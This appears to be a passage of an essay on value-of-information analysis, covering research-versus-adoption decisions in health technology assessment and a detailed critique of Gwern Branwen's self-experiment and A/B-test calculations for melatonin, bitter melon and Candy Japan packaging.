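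Eckermann and Willan did much of this work. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* shows that the expected value of sample information (EVSI) can be used to estimate the option value when the health service is waiting for a trial. Their 2007 paper, *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA*, compares adopting a treatment without a trial, adopting it with a trial, and delaying adoption for a trial. (HTA is health technology assessment, the evaluation of treatments for funding.) It shows that the cost of reversing a decision lowers the value of a trial that runs after adoption.

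Suppose, in the running example without the equipment, that going back to the old treatment would cost £100 for each remaining patient. The service would reverse only if the new estimate were below −£100. The chance of reversal falls from 8% to 4.5%, and each reversal gains £100 less. EVSI drops to £6.50 per patient, or about £59,000 in total, so the £80,000 trial is no longer worth running.

### Approval with research, or only in research

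Adoption can also prevent the research. Patients may refuse to enter a trial if they can get the new treatment outside it, ethics committees may object, and the manufacturer has little reason to test a product it already sells.

Griffin, Claxton and colleagues (2006) recognised this limit to the simple rule in *Dangerous Omissions*. They argued that an agency should not decide on expected net benefit alone if it cannot commission or require research. The 1999 argument requires someone to decide both whether to adopt a treatment and whether to seek more evidence, and many agencies can make only one of these decisions.

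The York group's answer was to add two options to approval and rejection. "Approval with research" means that everyone can have the treatment while a study continues. "Only in research" means that patients can have it only as part of a study. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2016), in *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies*, set out seven questions for choosing among the four:

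1. On current evidence, is the treatment worth its cost on average?
2. Would approval commit large sums that the service could not get back?
3. Is there enough uncertainty for a study to be worth considering?
4. Could the study go ahead if the treatment were approved, and could it if not?
5. Will time settle other uncertainties, such as future prices?
6. Would the study be worth more than it costs?
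7. Would approving now gain more than it gives up?

Suppose the new treatment in the running example cost £800 more than the old one, instead of £500 more, and approving it would make a trial impossible. Its expected net benefit is £200 per patient, so the service would adopt it under the simple rule. But the choice is now much closer, and the trial has an EVSI of £63 per patient, or £567,000 for 9,000 patients. Subtracting £80,000 for the trial and £200,000 for a year without the treatment leaves £287,000. The service should therefore use the treatment only in research, even though it expects the treatment to be cost-effective. At the original extra cost of £500, the service should adopt the treatment even if that rules out a trial.

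Some evidence, such as the frequency of rare side effects, may be available only once a treatment is in wide use. Approval with research can therefore make sense even for a treatment that is probably not worth its cost, if the research is valuable enough to outweigh the losses in the meantime.

Economists have built similar models of firms adopting new technology. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes one in which a firm adopts a technology if its expected benefit is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the benefit is below a lower one, and gathers information if it is in between. As in a significance test, a small positive estimate is not enough for adoption, but the gap between the thresholds depends on what the information costs and what it could achieve, and closes as evidence accumulates.

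The extra options also affect prices. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs*, show that a health service should approve a drug outright, instead of restricting it to research, only at a price below the one at which its expected net benefit reaches zero. A company can accept restricted use at a higher price, cut its price, or do the research before launch. Enforcing research after approval is harder. In 2011 the York group found that NICE had no credible way to make a company finish it, because withdrawing a treatment from patients over a missing study was not considered ethical.

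### Use by funders and health services

A study of HIV self-testing in Malawi compares two possible research projects. Woods, Schmitt and colleagues (2020), in *Practical metrics for establishing the health benefits of research*, measure health in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The testing programme costs $471 for each DALY it averts, just under the $500 at which they consider it worthwhile. One project would measure the programme's costs and take a year. The other would measure how many people it diagnoses and take three years. The table shows how many more DALYs each would avert than running the programme without research:

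| Timing | Cost study | Outcomes study |
|---|---|---|
| Results available at once | 89,375 | 41,740 |
| Programme runs during the study | 66,380 | 12,376 |
| Programme waits for the study | 66,996 | −19,869 |

Each study has a 33% chance of changing the decision, but the cost study would prevent larger losses. Waiting for the outcomes study would be worse than doing no research. These figures are upper limits in one respect, because they assume each study settles its question completely.

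They also depend heavily on the threshold. Woods and colleagues repeated the calculation at $138 per DALY, an estimate based on general health spending in Malawi. The uncertainty about costs and diagnoses was the same as before, but neither study had any value at this threshold because no plausible result would have made the programme worth funding.

In Britain, *Decision uncertainty and value of further research* applies the York checklist to a keyhole repair for complex aortic aneurysms. No randomised trial had tested the repair, but because few patients need it, perfect information was worth only about £11 million, too little to justify a large, long trial. Most of the uncertainty was about deaths during the operation, which a short trial or a good observational study could measure. The analysis supported using the procedure only in research.

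NICE often faces decisions of this kind. Vervaart reports that NICE appraised 229 new uses of cancer drugs between 2011 and 2022, and that in 158 of them (69%) fewer than half of the trial's participants had died. Companies were already running many of the trials that would supply the missing survival data. When they are, the health service does not pay for the research, and the main drawback of waiting is that patients miss the drug's benefits in the meantime.

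Funders have been slow to adopt these methods. In 2020, Woods and colleagues wrote that research funders did not routinely use such estimates, and suggested that funders could require them in grant applications or calculate them in-house. In 2024, Vervaart found that clear guidance and practical software were still lacking for applying the calculations to immature survival data. He published code that needs only the simulations companies already prepare for new drug appraisals.

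## How Gwern applies the method to self-experiments

Someone who tests a supplement on himself faces the same two decisions as a health service: whether to take it and whether to keep testing it. But he is usually the only patient, so he can't spread the cost of the research over 9,000 people.

Gwern Branwen writes about AI, psychology and statistics on his website. He has run many blinded experiments on himself, in which he does not know on a given day whether he has taken the real pill or a dummy. The site's *'QS' directory* (for "quantified self") includes experiments with vitamin D, magnesium, potassium, caffeine and tiny doses of LSD.

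Branwen's method is the same as Claxton's, but there is no sign that he took it from the 1999 paper. His reading list, the *'decision theory' directory*, doesn't include *The irrelevance of inference*, though it does include a 2001 paper by Claxton (misspelled "Caxton") on the value of information about Alzheimer's disease. The list also includes Raiffa and Schlaifer's 1961 book, which is the more likely link between Branwen and Claxton.

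### Melatonin

In May 2012 Branwen estimated what eight of his experiments were worth, in a post that still appears on LessWrong's *Value of Information* page. (LessWrong is a discussion forum.) The first was a test of melatonin, a hormone he took to sleep better:

1. Melatonin cost him about $10 a year. If he knew for certain that it did not work, he would stop buying it, and at a 5% discount rate the savings would be worth $205.
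2. His trial was imperfect, so he took off about 10%, leaving $184.
3. He was 80% sure that melatonin worked, in which case he would change nothing. He therefore multiplied $184 by 20% to get $36.80.

At $7 an hour, this justified about five hours of work. He guessed that he had spent 10 to 15.

A commenter pointed out that $205 is the value of learning for certain that the answer is negative, and that the value of perfect information is 20% of that, or $41. Branwen agreed to reword this.

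The commenter's other correction matters more. Branwen had assumed that he would stop taking melatonin after a negative result. If the trial gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, the chance that melatonin works after a negative result is:

- (0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17%

A 17% chance that melatonin works may be enough to keep taking it. Branwen credited it with cutting his sleep by 50 minutes a night, which at $7 an hour is worth about $2,100 a year. A 17% chance of that saving is worth about $370 a year, for $10 of pills. Even after a second negative trial, the remaining 1% chance would be worth about $23 a year, still more than the pills cost. On these figures the trial could not have changed what he did, so it was worth nothing. Taking 10% off the value of perfect information overstates what the trial was worth, because an imperfect trial can be worth nothing even when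 perfect information is valuable.

Branwen made a different mistake with Adderall, a prescription amphetamine. He valued a test of it at $512 by counting what he would save if he gave it up. But he was not a regular user, so the test could help only if it led him to start.

### Bitter melon

Bitter melon is an Asian fruit that may lower blood glucose. In 2015 Paul LaFontaine tested 900 mg of its extract on himself. For 20 days he decided at random each morning whether to take it with breakfast, and then he took it daily for 13 more days. He didn't use a placebo, and he measured his blood glucose before breakfast, at 10 am and at 3 pm. He found no significant effect, and his average glucose was slightly higher with the extract, so he stopped taking it.

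Branwen re-analysed the data in *Bitter Melon for blood glucose*. A simple comparison of daily totals gives a p-value of 0.29, but it doesn't account for the readings rising steadily by about 0.37 mg/dL a day over the five weeks. (Branwen writes "ng/ml", but the numbers are in milligrams per decilitre.) LaFontaine took the extract on all of the last 13 days, when his readings were highest, so the trend could look like an effect of the extract.

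Branwen's model allows for the trend, the time of day, exercise, differences between days and the meter's imprecision. With a nearly flat prior, the posterior mean for the extract's effect is a 3.99 mg/dL rise in glucose, with a standard deviation of 2.68, and the chance that the extract lowers glucose is 7%.

Modelling the data properly removed none of the apparent harm, though Gwern thought it had removed most of it. The simple comparison shows a rise of about 10 in the *total* of three daily readings, or 3.5 per reading, whereas his later estimates are already per reading.

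To decide whether LaFontaine should take the extract, Gwern converted its effect on glucose into dollars. A lifetime supply costs $901 after discounting, and he valued each 1 mg/dL reduction in glucose at $2,270 in avoided diabetes costs. Given the estimated effect, taking the extract has an expected loss of $9,925, so LaFontaine should not take it.

LaFontaine had reached the same decision from a non-significant result, but the two approaches give the same answer here only because the estimate was unfavourable. If the readings had shown a *fall* of 3.99 with the same uncertainty, the p-value would still have been far from significant, but taking the extract would have had an expected gain of about $8,200.

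Branwen calculates that perfect information would be worth $132 to LaFontaine. The extract is worth its cost if it lowers glucose by more than 0.4 mg/dL. That is unlikely, but if it does, LaFontaine would gain by finding out and taking it again. The normal shortcut from the previous section gives about $130.

### Where the bitter melon calculation goes wrong

Branwen then tried to calculate the EVSI of more readings. His code refits the model after each reading, works out the expected value of the better option, and records the change since the previous reading. He calls this change EVSI, but true EVSI can't be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore a result. His figures include a gain of $1,091 at the 16th reading and a loss of $1,174 at the 19th, which are just fluctuations in the early estimates.

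The code has three other faults:

- It subtracts the cost of all the readings so far from the gain due to the latest one. At $2 each, it charges $200 for the hundredth reading.
- It adds the $901 cost of the extract where it should subtract it, which makes taking the extract look $1,802 better than it is.
- To simulate readings beyond the 85 that LaFontaine collected, it resamples those 85. This assumes that new data will resemble the old, as the re-analysis of the TEXT ME trial did.

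Branwen concluded from this table, probably wrongly, that LaFontaine could have stopped after about 20 readings. If the estimated rise at that point was already 3.99 mg/dL, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of readings, the other 65 readings would have been worth about $1,100 and cost $130. Stopping would have made sense only if the estimated rise was nearly 9 mg/dL.

The $2,270 is also wrong. Branwen multiplied an American man's 32.8% lifetime risk of diabetes by a medical cost of $124,600, for an expected cost of $40,869. He then looked at a large trial of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, which he took to have lowered glucose by 7.2 mg/dL. The drug cut the risk of diabetes or death by 60%, leaving 40%, but Branwen counted the 40% as the reduction. The correct figure is 60% of $40,869 divided by 7.2, or $3,406 per mg/dL. (The trial reported a median fall in glucose closer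 to 9 mg/dL, which would bring the figure down to about $2,700.)

The normal shortcut can replace the EVSI table. At $2,270 per mg/dL, the posterior for the extract's net benefit has a standard deviation of about $6,080. Another 85 readings would halve the variance, so the future posterior mean has a standard deviation of about $4,300. The expected loss is 2.3 times that, and L(2.3) is about 0.0035, so the EVSI is about $4,300 × 0.0035, or $15. The new readings have about a 1% chance of reversing the decision.

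| | At $2,270 per mg/dL | At $3,406 per mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from taking the extract | $9,925 | $14,490 |
| Value of perfect information | $132 | $218 |
| Value of 85 more readings | $15 | $28 |
| Cost of 85 more readings | $170 | $170 |

Branwen's advice to stop testing therefore still holds, even though his table does not support it. It also depends little on the value of avoiding diabetes. He left out the lost years of healthy life, which would raise that value, and he may have overstated how much of the drug's benefit comes from lower glucose. But doubling the data would pay for itself only if each mg/dL were worth about $15,000.

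The prior matters more. Branwen says that a review of earlier studies would probably have given him a prior in favour of bitter melon, though he guesses that the data would soon have outweighed it. Suppose the prior was centred on a fall of 5 mg/dL, with a standard deviation of 5. At $3,406 per mg/dL, LaFontaine should still not take the extract, since the posterior mean is a rise of about 2 mg/dL. But with this prior, another 85 readings would be worth about $179, slightly more than they cost. I would not give this prior much weight, because it optimistically assumes that a fruit extract is more than half as effective as rosiglitazone.

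Branwen's main worry is the trend, and more readings would not settle it. A rise of 0.37 mg/dL a day is too steep to last, and he suspects that the test strips had expired. If so, another 85 readings from the same strips would have the same error.

The decision would also change if other people could use the results. A reader of the 2012 post asked Branwen whether he should count the benefit to his audience. He preferred not to, because a slightly generous guess of that benefit could justify almost any experiment. At $28 a person, seven people who responded to the extract exactly as LaFontaine does would justify the $170, but a trial on one man provides little evidence of how anyone else will respond.

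### A packaging test with more customers

Branwen applied the same method to a business in *Candy Japan's new box A/B test*. Candy Japan, which mails Japanese sweets to subscribers, sent 439 customers a decorated box and 442 the usual plain one. Of those who got the decorated box, 38.3% cancelled, compared with 39.6% of those who got the plain one. Branwen's test gives a p-value of 0.74.

He used a sceptical prior this time, because packaging rarely makes much difference to whether people cancel. Under the posterior, the decorated box has a 56% chance of reducing cancellations, with an average reduction of 0.21 percentage points. That reduction is worth about $4,000 in future profit, but the decorated boxes cost $0.33 more each, or $36,732 over the same period. The company should therefore keep the plain box, with or without a significance test. If the boxes had cost the same, the decorated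 one would have been the better choice despite the p-value.

His EVPI calculation leaves out the $36,732 cost of the boxes, so it counts any reduction in cancellations as a gain, however small, and gives $10,773. Including that cost lowers the EVPI to about $750. A sign of the mistake is that, before the test, he values perfect information at $9,656 but calculates an EVSI of only $1,002 for a trial with a million customers per group.

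The EVSI calculation is much better than the one for bitter melon, because it simulates new customers from the posterior. Testing another 1,000 customers per group would be worth about $4 and cost $330 in decorated boxes. Testing 8,000 per group would be worth $442 and cost $2,640. Branwen concludes that no further test of a fixed size is worthwhile.

However, this conclusion depends on a prior that is narrower than he intended. He wanted 95% of the probability for each group's cancellation rate to lie between 34% and 44%. He checked this using the lowest and highest of 100,000 random draws, a range that covers far more than 95% of the distribution. The prior he used puts 95% of the probability between 37% and 41%.

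With the prior he described, the new box still has an expected loss of about $22,000, so the adoption decision doesn't change. But testing another 1,000 customers per group would be worth roughly $4,000, more than the $330 cost. That prior is arguably too wide, since it allows the two boxes to differ by as much as 7 percentage points. If 95% of the probability is instead on differences of less than 5 points, the test is still worth about $1,500. The research decision is more sensitive to the prior than the adoption decision because it depends on how likely large effects are.

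Branwen also suggests Thompson sampling, which avoids the need to choose a sample size. The company would send each customer the decorated box with a probability equal to the current chance that it is profitable, which was 7% after the test, and would update that chance as customers cancelled or stayed. This combines the adoption and research decisions, and it suits a company that can switch boxes at will.

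### After many null results

*Self-experiment risk-taking interview* (Van Nostrand and Branwen, 2026) discusses why Branwen had not run a self-experiment for several years. He still thinks that most self-experimenters fool themselves. In a year of his own records, low-level laser therapy was strongly correlated with better results, but when he flipped a coin to decide whether to use it, the effect went to zero. He suspects that good days had led him to use the laser.

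Gwern stopped mainly because he lost faith in what he was measuring. He kept getting null results for things he was fairly sure had an effect. On his most productive days, he often worked on a single project, skipped the gym and went to bed late, so an intervention that helped him could make his recorded scores worse.

A larger sample would not fix this. Expected net benefit is a good guide only if the scale captures what the person cares about, and EVSI calculated on the wrong scale estimates the value of learning about the wrong outcome. A health service has a similar problem if QALYs miss something patients value, but it at least has an agreed measure. Branwen has sketched a statistical model in which a good day can raise some scores and lower others, but he has not tested it on an experiment.

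Self-experiments can also take a long time. Branwen says that a daily intervention might need a month or two of data, while one that takes three days to start working might need six months. Testing whether two interventions interact takes about 16 times as much data, by a rule of thumb he attributes to Gelman.

Gwern still sometimes calculates the value of information when designing an experiment, but he considers these calculations "always so incomplete". He uses them to work out the consequences of what he already believes and to ask how useful a result would be, then decides by intuition. This is sensible given how much the bitter melon and packaging results depend on the inputs, though checking the answer against a few different priors would take only minutes.

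In 2012, Gwern estimated that testing whether evening doses of vitamin D harmed his sleep was worth $67. In 2026, he said the cost-effective choice would have been to skip the test and take vitamin D in the morning, which costs nothing. He ran the test out of curiosity and found that evening doses made his sleep worse. He now takes vitamin D only in the morning, still takes melatonin, keeps his screens tinted red at night and has given up on small doses of LSD.
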